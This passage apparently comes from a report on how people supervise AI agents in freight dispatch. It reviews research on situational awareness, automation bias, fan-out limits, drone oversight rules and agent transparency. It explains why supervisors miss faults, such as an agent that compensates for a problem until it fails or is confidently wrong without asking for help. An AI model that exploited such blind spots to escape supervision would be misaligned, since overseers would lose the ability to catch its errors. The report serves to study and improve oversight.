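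The two results are compatible if software is better at calculating a whole day's routes and drivers are better at judging when cruise control suits the road. The driving study also suggests that, at dispatch desks, removing a supervisor's official means of intervening may only push them towards a less efficient one. A dispatcher who cannot change an assignment on the screen can still phone the driver, and the agent's later plans will not account for the call.

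An off switch can be dangerous when the system exists for safety. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of the more than 500 truck drivers surveyed did not use their assistance systems continuously. Lane-keeping assistance was the least popular, and 56% of drivers turned it off, while 5% turned off emergency braking. Loske and Klumpp measured efficiency, so their findings don't justify making emergency braking optional.

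### Supervising an agent at Alibaba

The largest experiment on supervision comes from customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 workers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, who handled 680,676 chats in August 2024. The chats are not logistics decisions, but unlike the other studies, this one used random assignment in a real firm, with people who supervised an agent as part of their ordinary job.

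For the first two weeks, everyone worked without the agent. For the next 17 days, Alibaba gave it to 302 of the workers. The agent handled chats about standard problems on its own, and these chats made up about 6% of the total. The worker assigned to each one could watch it and take over at any time. Monitoring software also alerted the worker when the agent could not solve a problem or when a customer seemed upset. These workers handled all their other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 workers continued without the agent.

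Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back with the same problem. By this measure, the supervised arrangement kept a small efficiency gain. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

The overall figures combine two kinds of chat with very different results. Chats that the agent could handle became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. One check, which analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, also found that more of these customers came back. Chats that the workers handled alone became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09.

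Alibaba probably saved more time through that second improvement than on the chats it gave to the agent, because workers handled about 94% of the chats themselves. With the agent taking some of their work, they switched away from a customer less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. An evaluation of only the agent's own chats would probably have missed most of the benefit.

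Wang and colleagues then grouped the agent's 11,069 chats by what the supervisor did and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem the agent could not solve | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
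| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, on weak evidence | Down 0.52 |

Wang and colleagues report their logarithmic estimates of duration as percentages without converting them, so they give the largest saving as 64.6% instead of 48%.

All of the time saved on the agent's chats came from those in which nobody stepped in. When a person took over, the chat lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start, because the customer had already spent time with the agent. These chats may also have been harder in ways the matching missed. Still, a handover adds time, so a firm that wants to keep its efficiency gain needs an agent that can finish most of the cases it starts.

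When the agent could not solve a technical problem, the supervisors did preserve quality, and those customers ended up as satisfied as customers who had dealt with a person throughout. Handling a logistics exception such as a missing customs code is probably closer to solving a technical problem than to dealing with an angry customer, although a container that is three days late may well involve both a technical problem and an angry shipper.

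Upset customers were much harder to win back. The alert tended to come late in the conversation, and workers then sent about one message fewer than in the other takeovers and did less to seek information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they saw little chance of success. Pay may also have played a part, since workers earned the same for one of these chats whether they or the agent resolved it.

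In chats where nobody stepped in, the problem was resolved about as often as usual, but customers' ratings fell almost as far as those of customers whom the software had flagged as upset. A firm that measured only speed and repeat contacts would miss most of this dissatisfaction. The agent dates from the summer of 2024, and a current one would probably write better and need human help less often.

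### Specialised and mixed roles

Everyone who supervised the agent at Taobao also handled ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues discuss an alternative in which some workers would only supervise and others would handle the remaining chats from start to finish. They expect specialist supervisors to notice an unhappy customer sooner and to step in more willingly. But these specialists would spend their days with customers the agent had already frustrated, which could be exhausting, and they would gradually become less familiar with the problems customers bring.

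The experiment tested only the mixed role, so these expectations about specialists are untested arguments. The evidence for the mixed role is that workers did better in the chats they handled themselves. This does not prove that the role caused the improvement, because workers who handed the same 6% of chats to a separate team of supervisors might also have had more attention for the rest.

With mixed roles, each planner in a freight office would supervise the agent's routine loads and also plan difficult shipments, such as oversized machinery or containers stuck in customs. Planners would keep dealing with carriers and docks, and would have more time for the shipments that need it. While working on a customs problem, though, a planner might overlook a routine load that is going wrong. A specialist who only supervised the agent would have fewer distractions, but might eventually know the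 warehouse only through the agent's screen.

A firm with several terminals could try both roles for a few months and compare them on total cost, including the planners' hours. The comparison should include the shipments people plan themselves as well as those given to the agent, since most of the time savings at Taobao probably came from the work people did themselves.

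## How supervisors lose situational awareness

Planners who assign every truck themselves learn a lot without trying to. For example, a planner who was on the phone to the driver when truck 12 left Utrecht late knows to expect it at the next customer at about eleven. Planners who only watch an agent assign the trucks have less reason to learn such details, and may not notice the gap in their knowledge until something goes wrong.

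Suppose the system that reports truck positions freezes at 10:40. The agent keeps assigning loads to its 40 trucks using the last positions it received, and no alert appears on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor has to notice that the trucks on the map have stopped moving, understand that the agent is planning from old positions, and work out which loads will be late. They may then have to plan the rest of the day by hand. The out-of-the-loop problem makes each of these steps harder.

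### Watching instead of planning

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem, written mostly with process plants in mind. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which tends to include the hardest tasks. Operators also have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Ironically, only someone already controlling the plant can do these jobs well.

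Some of what an operator knows is short-lived. Someone running a plant by hand remembers the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which tell them what to expect next. This knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to replace the agent's plan at 10:45 has no such time to prepare. The screen may list every truck and load, but the supervisor hasn't yet worked out which driver is about to run out of legal hours or which customer can wait.

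Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested how automation affects situational awareness in a navigation task. An expert system, an early form of AI that applies hand-written rules, helped people with the task and then failed. People with lower awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had gone from actively working through the problem to passively taking in the answer.

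Endsley reports in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that, in experiments with different levels of automation, people recovered most slowly from a failure when the system had let them queue tasks in advance. A planner who approves the whole afternoon's loads at noon could be similarly slow to recover from a failure at three o'clock.

### Rare faults

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge takes this limit from laboratory research on vigilance published in 1950. A supervisor might therefore miss a position feed that freezes in the fourth hour of a quiet shift.

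Supervisors find it harder to stay aware of what an agent is doing as the agent becomes more reliable. If an agent makes 400 assignments a day and one in 2,000 is seriously wrong, the supervisor will see a serious error about once a week. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the supervisor will see one about every ten weeks, and will probably have stopped looking closely long before then. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues use Endsley's term for this, the "automation conundrum", in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (2025). The firm still gains from the better agent, but it shouldn't assume that the supervisor will catch the remaining errors.

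Making supervisors log truck positions every hour would do little to keep them aware of those positions, because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms are more useful, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. According to Endsley, the automatic warning for this mistake had also failed, and the crew were unaware of either problem.

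A capable agent can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a depot is gradually losing drivers to a competitor. Each day, the agent covers the gaps with spare trucks and agency drivers, and every delivery arrives on time. The supervisor sees good results for three weeks. Then one morning there are no spares left, and 15 loads have no truck. A planner who had been phoning round for drivers would have noticed the shortage in the first week. Bainbridge describes the same effect in process control, where the automatic system corrects a drifting variable until the drift is too large to correct, and advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

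### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a supervisor to miss a problem or act on bad advice. With the frozen feed, a supervisor might see no alert and assume the trucks are where the map shows them. Or the supervisor might accept the agent's proposal to send truck 12 to an urgent collection in Utrecht, even though the driver had called from Rotterdam ten minutes earlier.

The order in which supervisors see information can affect their situational awareness. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A supervisor who first sees that the agent chose truck 12 may check whether that truck could do the job without asking which truck would be best.

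People can also rely on the software to tell them where to look. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability*, a 2025 study of simulated air traffic control, participants had a more advanced form of automation and a simpler one, which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. They were worse at noticing failures of the advanced automation when the highlighting failed too. When the highlighting still worked, having both could help.

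A supervisor at a dispatch desk could easily lose situational awareness by checking an agent against a dashboard that uses the same position feed. Many dashboards colour late trucks red, but if an error in the feed makes late trucks appear on time, the dashboard and the agent will both be wrong, and a supervisor who looks only for red trucks will miss the delays. A separate source, such as delivery scans from customers, would give the supervisor a better chance of noticing the error.

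### Loss of skill

Supervisors need skill as well as awareness to take over a plan, and the two are connected because people must know what a normal day looks like before they can recognise an unusual one. Bainbridge argues that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute.

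The first planners to supervise an agent will probably do well, since they spent years planning by hand. Bainbridge observed this in plants where former manual operators monitored the new systems, and she warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. The agents' good results in the Van Berkel trial depended on planners who knew the customers, so the same desk may do less well in ten years. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills they need to step in, and that even experts rely on it too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise.

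Agents also tend to fail on difficult days. If an agent fails during a port strike, the supervisor needs more planning skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

Some operators dislike losing their skill so much that they resist automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. A person who rarely does the work has a dull job with a lot of responsibility and no way to stay qualified for it.

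Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Half a day of manual planning a month would take about 2.5% of a planner's working time and reduce the efficiency gain modestly, though nobody has shown that half a day is enough. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on real faults.

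### Plans that change too fast to read

Suppose the agent revises its plan every five minutes, and each revision changes 25 loads. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to read and judge each change, reviewing one revision takes over six minutes. The next revision arrives before they finish, and they are soon judging assignments that the agent has already changed.

Bainbridge argues that when a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. Reading faster would not solve this. To check the details, they would need a computer that decides by a method and at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A carrier could, for example, limit full revisions to one every half hour and allow only urgent changes in between. The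 loss of efficiency might be small. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the operator who accepted every plan covered more ground with their vehicles when new plans came less often.

Supervisors can also take a long time to understand a problem after they notice it. Endsley describes the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, who meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified it by the letter R, so they entered "R" into the flight computer, but the computer's database used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali, and more than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, and turned back towards their course. The aircraft was descending throughout, with no sign that the crew knew how close the ground was, and it hit a mountain.

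The crew's display showed the route clearly but not the terrain. A dispatch screen can have a similar gap if it shows where each truck is going but not the queue at the dock. While the supervisor finds out why the agent sent truck 12 north, the agent keeps assigning new loads to the other 39 trucks.

People in automated road vehicles have even less time. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review in which they often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take control. Dispatchers usually have longer, but they have many more vehicles to catch up on.

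### Missing feedback

A supervisor sees only the results of the agent's choices, so after a year they may be able to predict what the agent will do without knowing whether something else would work better. Planners who work by hand don't see how a rejected assignment would have turned out either, but they vary their choices from day to day, and over the years they learn that one route is slow on Fridays and that a certain driver unloads quickly. If the agent's plans always cost 5% more than necessary, the supervisor sees nothing wrong because the loads still arrive.

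Endsley and Kiris list changes in feedback among the causes of lost awareness. Much of the feedback at a dispatch desk used to come by phone. A planner would call a driver about the next job and hear about a two-hour queue at the port. If the agent sends jobs straight to the driver's app, the planner and driver may not speak all day.

### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it in several ways. The best-known method is the freeze probe, which Endsley introduced in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks the participant what was happening. The table shows how this and three other methods apply to a dispatch desk.

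| Method | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe | Blanks the screen and asks where truck 12 is, why it is there and whether it will be late | Good supervisors may not memorise what they can look up |
| Self-rating | Asks supervisors how well they understood the situation | People who have missed a fault don't know that they missed it |
| Time to notice a fault | Secretly freezes the position feed and times the response | After one or two faults, people start to expect them |
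| Observer's score | Has an experienced planner watch and give marks | The observer sees what people do, but cannot see what they understand |

These measures of situational awareness can disagree about the same person. One supervisor may give their own awareness full marks although the map has been frozen for ten minutes. Another may do badly on a freeze probe because they never memorise positions, yet be the first to notice that the map has frozen because a customer's delivery scan doesn't match it.

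*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) cites an experiment by Roth and others in which showing people more of an automated system's workings improved their awareness as measured by a freeze probe, but not as measured by a common self-rating scale. One explanation is that the scale mostly measures people's confidence in their own awareness.

Researchers also disagree about which questions to ask. Knowing that a valve is important is different from knowing whether it is open. A supervisor could likewise explain why truck positions matter to the agent without knowing that the positions on the screen are out of date.

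### Helicopter pilots with a planning agent

Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, used the freeze probe to study mission planning. Military helicopter pilots flew simulated transport missions while commanding three drones. During each mission, units on the ground asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the existing plan. A dispatcher faces a similar task when another depot asks to borrow a truck.

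The pilots worked in three ways. They planned by hand, chose from an unranked list of workable plans, or received the plan that the agent rated best, which they could confirm or change. Ten pilots, with an average of 2,486 flight hours, each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. Once in each mission, the simulator froze without warning. The pilots then marked the three drones on an empty map and drew a line around the area where each might be.

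The table shows how the averages changed from those for planning by hand.

| | Agent lists several plans | Agent proposes one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 29% shorter | 34% shorter |
| Error in the drones' positions | 3% smaller | 25% larger |
| Area where a drone might be | 21% smaller | 30% larger |
| Workload, on a scale from 0 to 6 | 0.25 higher | 0.25 lower |

With a single proposal, pilots answered fastest and found the work easiest, but they had the poorest idea of where their drones were. The larger areas they drew suggest they knew this, and some said so. Roth and Schulte's explanation is that people who work through a decision remember it and the reasons for it, and can later use both to reconstruct where everything should be.

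These pilots had the final say, so the result weakens the argument that having to confirm decisions keeps people engaged. Confirming a single proposal may not take enough thought. Choosing from several plans took slightly more effort, but it brought most of the gain in speed with no apparent loss of awareness. For difficult loads, a carrier could try showing the dispatcher three suitable trucks, unranked, instead of one.

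The evidence is thin, though. Roth and Schulte say their results are not statistically significant but later describe the difference in position errors as significant, so it is safer to treat the figures as trends. They measured how fast pilots dealt with a request but did not report how good the resulting plans were. Part of the gain in speed may have come from the buttons, which were further apart when pilots planned by hand. The freeze probe covered only positions, the first level of awareness. The experiment did not include an agent failure, so it cannot show whether pilots with a poorer picture of the situation would have been worse at taking over.

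### Medical delivery drones

*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* comes closer to everyday logistics and found almost no difference in pilots' awareness between low-autonomy and high-autonomy drone flights. In the summer of 2025, researchers observed flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test sites in upstate New York. The drone had little autonomy and stayed within the pilot's sight on 16 flights, and had more autonomy and flew out of sight on three. Two observers, both qualified drone pilots, scored awareness from 1 to 4 by how well the pilots monitored the drone's altitude. The pilots received the top mark on all three high-autonomy flights and scored only slightly lower on the others.

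This is weak evidence that autonomy is harmless. The same two men, aged 41 and 43 and with similar experience, flew all 19 flights. The researchers calculated that their chance of detecting a real difference in the pilots' performance was between 19% and 61%, depending on the measure. The score also cannot show improvement in a pilot who already has the top mark, or distinguish a good pilot from an excellent one when both have it.

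The two kinds of flight differed in whether the pilot could see the drone, as well as in autonomy. A pilot who cannot see the drone has to follow it on a screen, and may concentrate harder because the flight is riskier. This could have offset any loss from watching instead of flying. The flights also took place in good weather and lasted only 2 to 23 minutes, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge says attention fails. A dispatcher's shift lasts many times longer. The paper describes its results as preliminary and reports plans to collect more data.

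### Students and professionals

Larger bodies of evidence more strongly support the idea that automation reduces awareness, but researchers dispute how far it applies to experienced staff. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The meta-analysis found that as automation increased, people performed better and had less work when the automation worked, but had poorer awareness and coped worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

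The results on awareness were less consistent than this summary suggests. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The harm after a failure was greatest when the software began to select the action as well as analyse the situation, which fits what happened to the helicopter pilots. Software that recommends a truck is already selecting an action.

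*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that 30 participants had higher situational awareness when software selected among the options. But they recovered more slowly from a failure if the software had also been carrying out the task. So a supervisor may understand the situation well and still be slow to take over, perhaps because they are out of practice.

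Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situational awareness, and none of those three found that automation changed it.

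Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with software that helped them follow test procedures. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and it improved their situational awareness on the study's measure.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was a different kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the software that helped the operators kept working. At a dispatch desk, the equivalent would be a truck breaking down while the agent works normally, and a good agent might well help the supervisor deal with that. A frozen position feed is different because the agent itself gives bad advice. Wickens and colleagues also object that the awareness test asked operators which readings were important instead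 of what the readings were. Operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did match the lumberjack effect.

Neither the nuclear experiment nor the meta-analysis settles whether professionals notice when their software is wrong, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. A carrier should probably not assume that its dispatchers will lose awareness as quickly as students who learned a task that morning, but the dispatchers' experience does not guarantee that they will keep it.

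*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situational awareness and task performance. Because the association is moderate, many people will understand the situation and still decide badly, so a firm would need to measure both awareness and performance.

### Planners and shore control rooms

None of these experiments measured the situational awareness of planners who supervise an ordering or dispatch agent. The main logistics trials measured other things, such as profit in the inventory game and punctuality at Van Berkel. The closest evidence from professionals who share a traffic-planning task with software is probably the air traffic control simulation by de Rooij and colleagues, though it relied mainly on the controllers' own reports of their attention.

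Some evidence comes from shipping, where people monitor vessels from the shore. According to Saghafian and colleagues, a 2018 study by Man and others found that remote operators had more difficulty forming an accurate picture of the situation and choosing the safest action. Experienced operators did better, avoiding unnecessary interventions and coping with emergencies in which several alarms sounded at once. This supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations, since shore operators who have never worked on a ship lack that experience.

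A carrier could measure its own planners' awareness fairly cheaply by replaying a recorded day on a training copy of the system and stopping at random moments to ask questions. Each planner would be asked where five trucks are, why the agent gave each one its current load, and which deliveries will be late by the end of the afternoon. These questions cover all three levels of awareness. The same planners would then plan a similar day by hand and answer similar questions. In one later session, the firm could freeze the position feed without warning and time how long each planner takes to notice, find the cause and produce a workable plan.

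## How many agents can one person supervise?

A carrier that hands dispatching to agents saves wages only if each supervisor can look after more trucks than a planner did. Suppose 12 planners run 120 trucks, ten each, and the carrier gives every truck its own agent, as in the Talking Trucks project. If a supervisor can watch only ten agents, the carrier still needs 12 people. It needs six at 20 agents each, three at 40, and one at 120. Going from ten agents to 20 cuts six jobs, while going from 40 to 120 cuts only two more and leaves the one remaining supervisor without help on a bad day.

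### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have studied this question for over 20 years, partly for the same reason. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, mention lower labour costs as one motive for putting one person in charge of several robots. They trace the standard formula to papers from 2004 and 2005. It gives the "fan-out", the number of machines one person can handle:

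fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unaided before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose each truck's agent runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. After helping one truck, the supervisor has nine minutes before that truck needs help again, enough time to help nine others for one minute each. One person can therefore supervise ten trucks, or 9/1 + 1.

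In this example, ten agents take up all of the supervisor's time, leaving no breaks. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) cites research suggesting that people should spend no more than 70% of their time interacting with agents. That limit would reduce the ten agents to seven.

### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula also assumes that help arrives the moment an agent needs it. In practice, a truck may have to wait while the supervisor finishes with another one, or because the supervisor has lost situational awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan add both delays to the time each intervention takes:

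fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time lost through poor awareness) + 1

The supervisor might also need another minute each time to regain awareness, for example to notice that truck 12 has stopped and remember where it was going. The fan-out would then fall to 9/(1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5, so one person could handle only five agents. The carrier with 120 trucks would need 24 supervisors, twice the number of planners they replaced.

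Making agents more independent helps but doesn't remove the problem. If an agent runs for 59 minutes between one-minute interventions, one person can handle 60 agents. If the supervisor needs an extra minute to regain awareness before each intervention, that number falls to 30. Catching up probably takes longer after an hour away from an agent, because more has changed. If it takes five minutes, one person can handle ten agents.

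The corrected formula is still only a rough guide. A truck waits in the queue while the supervisor works on another truck, so its waiting time isn't extra work for the supervisor. The length of the queue also depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to calculate. Some delays also matter much more than others. A load of detergent might safely wait half an hour for a decision, but a load of vaccines in a warm trailer might not. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski describe a later model that includes how long a person has to solve a problem before it causes damage.

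### Four drones and one operator

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan tested the effect of waiting in a military simulator. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four armed drones. The drones flew themselves, while the operator adjusted their routes and schedules so that they reached 19 targets on time. Each person completed two half-hour sessions with unexpected changes, such as a new target appearing or a drone having to return to base. One session had seven changes and the other had 13.

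The researchers gave three people each of four levels of decision support. The table shows how the groups compared in the busy session.

| What the software did | Performance and awareness | Wrong targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the drones' schedules in tables | In between | Most |
| Showed the schedules as timelines | In between | Joint fewest |
| Showed timelines, highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes | Worst | Joint fewest |
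| Showed timelines, and armed and fired unless the operator cancelled within 30 seconds | Best | More than with either of the other timeline displays |

For both performance and awareness, only the gap between the best and worst groups was statistically significant. In the quieter session, the four groups performed about equally well. Operators destroyed only eight wrong targets across all the sessions, so the differences in the last column may be due to chance.

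The poor result for suggestions surprised the researchers. The highlighted busy periods tempted operators to rearrange the whole schedule, and they kept asking for later deadlines while other drones needed immediate attention. A dispatcher could make the same mistake by spending ten minutes on a tight 6 p.m. slot while a truck waits outside a locked gate.

The highest level of automation, in which the software acted unless somebody stopped it, resembles the supervisory role. Operators at this level had more time to watch the map and understood the current situation better, but they were no better at anticipating what would happen next. They also sometimes let the software fire on targets that headquarters had already cancelled. A firm with a similar arrangement could get good average results and still need a separate safeguard against rare, expensive mistakes.

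Drones waited mostly because nobody had noticed a problem. This lost awareness accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busy one, while queues accounted for 5% and 11%. More automation shortened drones' waits during interventions, but it did not reliably shorten the waits caused by lost awareness. The researchers concluded that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous they are.

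The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment could not locate the limit because every operator had four drones. Operators had also trained for only about two hours, and the researchers expected that more training would reduce the delays from lost awareness. Those delays had a strong negative correlation with performance (−0.89), partly because a missed target both lowered the performance score and added 30 seconds of waiting time. The awareness score has a similar weakness, since it came from observers' ratings that took missed targets and delays into account. The researchers also asked operators questions about the situation, but dropped the results because the answers did not match the ratings.

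The recordings also show what people do when they have too much to supervise. One operator left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its last three targets, but two of the operator's other drones stayed on plan. Another operator tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with every one, but got sharply better results after giving up on one of them. A carrier could decide in advance which loads a dispatcher may abandon in an emergency, so that the dispatcher doesn't have to choose while overloaded.

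Other experiments give different limits. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed 35 non-military studies of one person with several robots, most of them about search and rescue. Two proposed a limit of nine robots per person, and another found that performance levelled off at about six. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan cite a study in which navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated missiles, which could change target but needed no help with flying. The limit evidently depends on what the person has to do for the machines, so a carrier can't simply adopt a number from a robot experiment.

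### Why the formula fails for planning agents

The fan-out formula was designed for robots that mostly do separate jobs. If one search robot gets stuck behind a wall, freeing it does not usually create work for the others. Logistics decisions are more closely linked. If a dispatcher takes a load away from truck 12, another truck has to carry it and may then miss its own next collection. Suppose that after each one-minute correction, the dispatcher must also spend a minute checking each of two other trucks. The time per intervention rises to three minutes, and the fan-out in the original example falls from ten to four.

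ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance that studies drones, ran separate experiments on loosely and tightly coupled tasks in its study of how one person supervises several aircraft. A carrier could make a similar distinction. Trucks that serve different regions from different depots are loosely coupled, so one dispatcher may be able to supervise many. Trucks that share a dock, a pool of drivers and a set of delivery slots are tightly coupled, so one dispatcher will probably supervise fewer.

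The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for many agents needing help at once. Suppose a supervisor has 60 agents that each need one minute of help an hour, spread evenly through the day. If a port closes and every agent needs three minutes of help at once, the last agent waits 177 minutes. With 20 agents per supervisor, the longest wait would be 57 minutes, which may still be too long. A firm that bases its staffing on an ordinary day will therefore have too few supervisors during a disruption, unless it can call in other planners quickly.

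The most serious problem is that an agent can be wrong without asking for help. Neglect time should end when the agent's performance becomes unacceptable, but a firm that measures it from software records will probably record the time until the agent's next request instead. An agent that orders twice as much detergent as the warehouse needs, with high confidence, may make no requests at all. Its measured neglect time could then be months, and the formula would imply that one person can supervise thousands of agents like it.

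Supervisors therefore need time for checks that no agent has requested. In the example with 60 agents, suppose the supervisor also checks each agent six times an hour, for 30 seconds each time. Each agent then takes four minutes an hour instead of one, and one person can supervise only 15. Well-designed alerts could replace some of these checks, but only for faults that the alerts can detect.

Even counting the agents can be difficult. Alibaba's replenishment system could count as a single agent, although no supervisor could review all its orders. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that some systems add agents while they are running. They argue that delegation between agents increases the supervisor's load and leaves less time to intervene, and that agents that change with experience are harder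 for people to predict. Their paper examines testing methods for military systems and does not measure how many agents an operator can handle. But a carrier whose truck agents can create other agents would have the same difficulty, because the supervisor's workload could grow even if the number of trucks stayed the same.

A carrier would do better to measure workload per decision, including linked decisions and routine checks, use that to estimate how many agents one dispatcher can supervise, and then test the estimate on a recorded bad day. If a dispatcher with 20 trucks can cope with a replay of last winter's worst snowstorm, that is better evidence for the ratio than the formula.

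### Delivery drones in the United States

Drone delivery companies face the same staffing question, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve their answer. The FAA has proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Badgi (2026) explains in *Beyond Line of Sight* that these rules would replace one-off waivers.

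The rules are not yet final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that they had been under White House review since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue them by 7 December 2026, 16 months after it published the proposal. In January 2026, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened the proposal for comments. The agency wanted more views on how aircraft broadcast their positions and which aircraft should give way, but not on how many drones a person may supervise.

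The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, published with the proposal in August 2025, names two supervisory jobs:

| Job | Proposed responsibility |
|---|---|
| Operations supervisor | Overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and staff training |
| Flight coordinator | Direct oversight of the aircraft, and intervention when safety requires it |

The flight coordinator is a supervisor like a dispatcher, while the operations supervisor is more like a dispatch office manager. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. According to DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025), the FAA reasons that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous.

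The fact sheet lists the two jobs under companies that need a full operating certificate because their drones or fleets pose a higher risk. NAAA, the trade association for agricultural aviation, reads the proposal as requiring both jobs at companies with the simpler permit too.

The fact sheet sets no standard ratio of drones to people. The FAA would review case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that the draft would let one supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some situations, such as when the system has passed a certain validation check. Some experts find some of the draft's distinctions about supervision inconsistent.

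Judging each case separately makes sense because the limit depends so much on the task, but the decision then relies heavily on the evidence a company submits. A company that wants one coordinator for 20 drones could show the regulator an ordinary day when the coordinator has little to do. A trial in which a sudden storm forces all 20 drones to change course would be much more informative.

The delivery company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot from the rules. It calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term and argues that the change would weaken established standards for certifying aviators. Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators gives this objection some support, because coordinators who have never flown a drone may find it harder to take over. But even a certified, experienced pilot might be unable to help 20 drones in the same minute.

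Research for NASA suggests that the amount of communication required affects a supervisor's workload and performance more than the number of drones does (DRONELIFE, 2026). If this also holds for trucks, a dispatcher whose drivers and customers phone all day will reach their limit with fewer agents than one who gets few calls. Samantha Emerson, who leads the project at the research company Aptima, told DRONELIFE that the right ratio of drones to people also depends on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role.

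## Does showing the agent's reasoning help?

A dispatcher with 20 trucks may see the agent move a load from one truck to another and not know why. Finding out could take several minutes of checking the map, the drivers' hours and the customer's delivery times. If the screen showed the agent's reasons, the dispatcher might be able to judge the change in seconds. Researchers call this transparency. Most experiments find that it helps people understand an agent, but the evidence that it helps them catch the agent's mistakes is much less consistent.

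### Three levels of transparency

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used model that Chen's group first published in 2014. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. The first covers the agent's plan and current state, the second its reasons and constraints, and the third its forecasts and their uncertainty.

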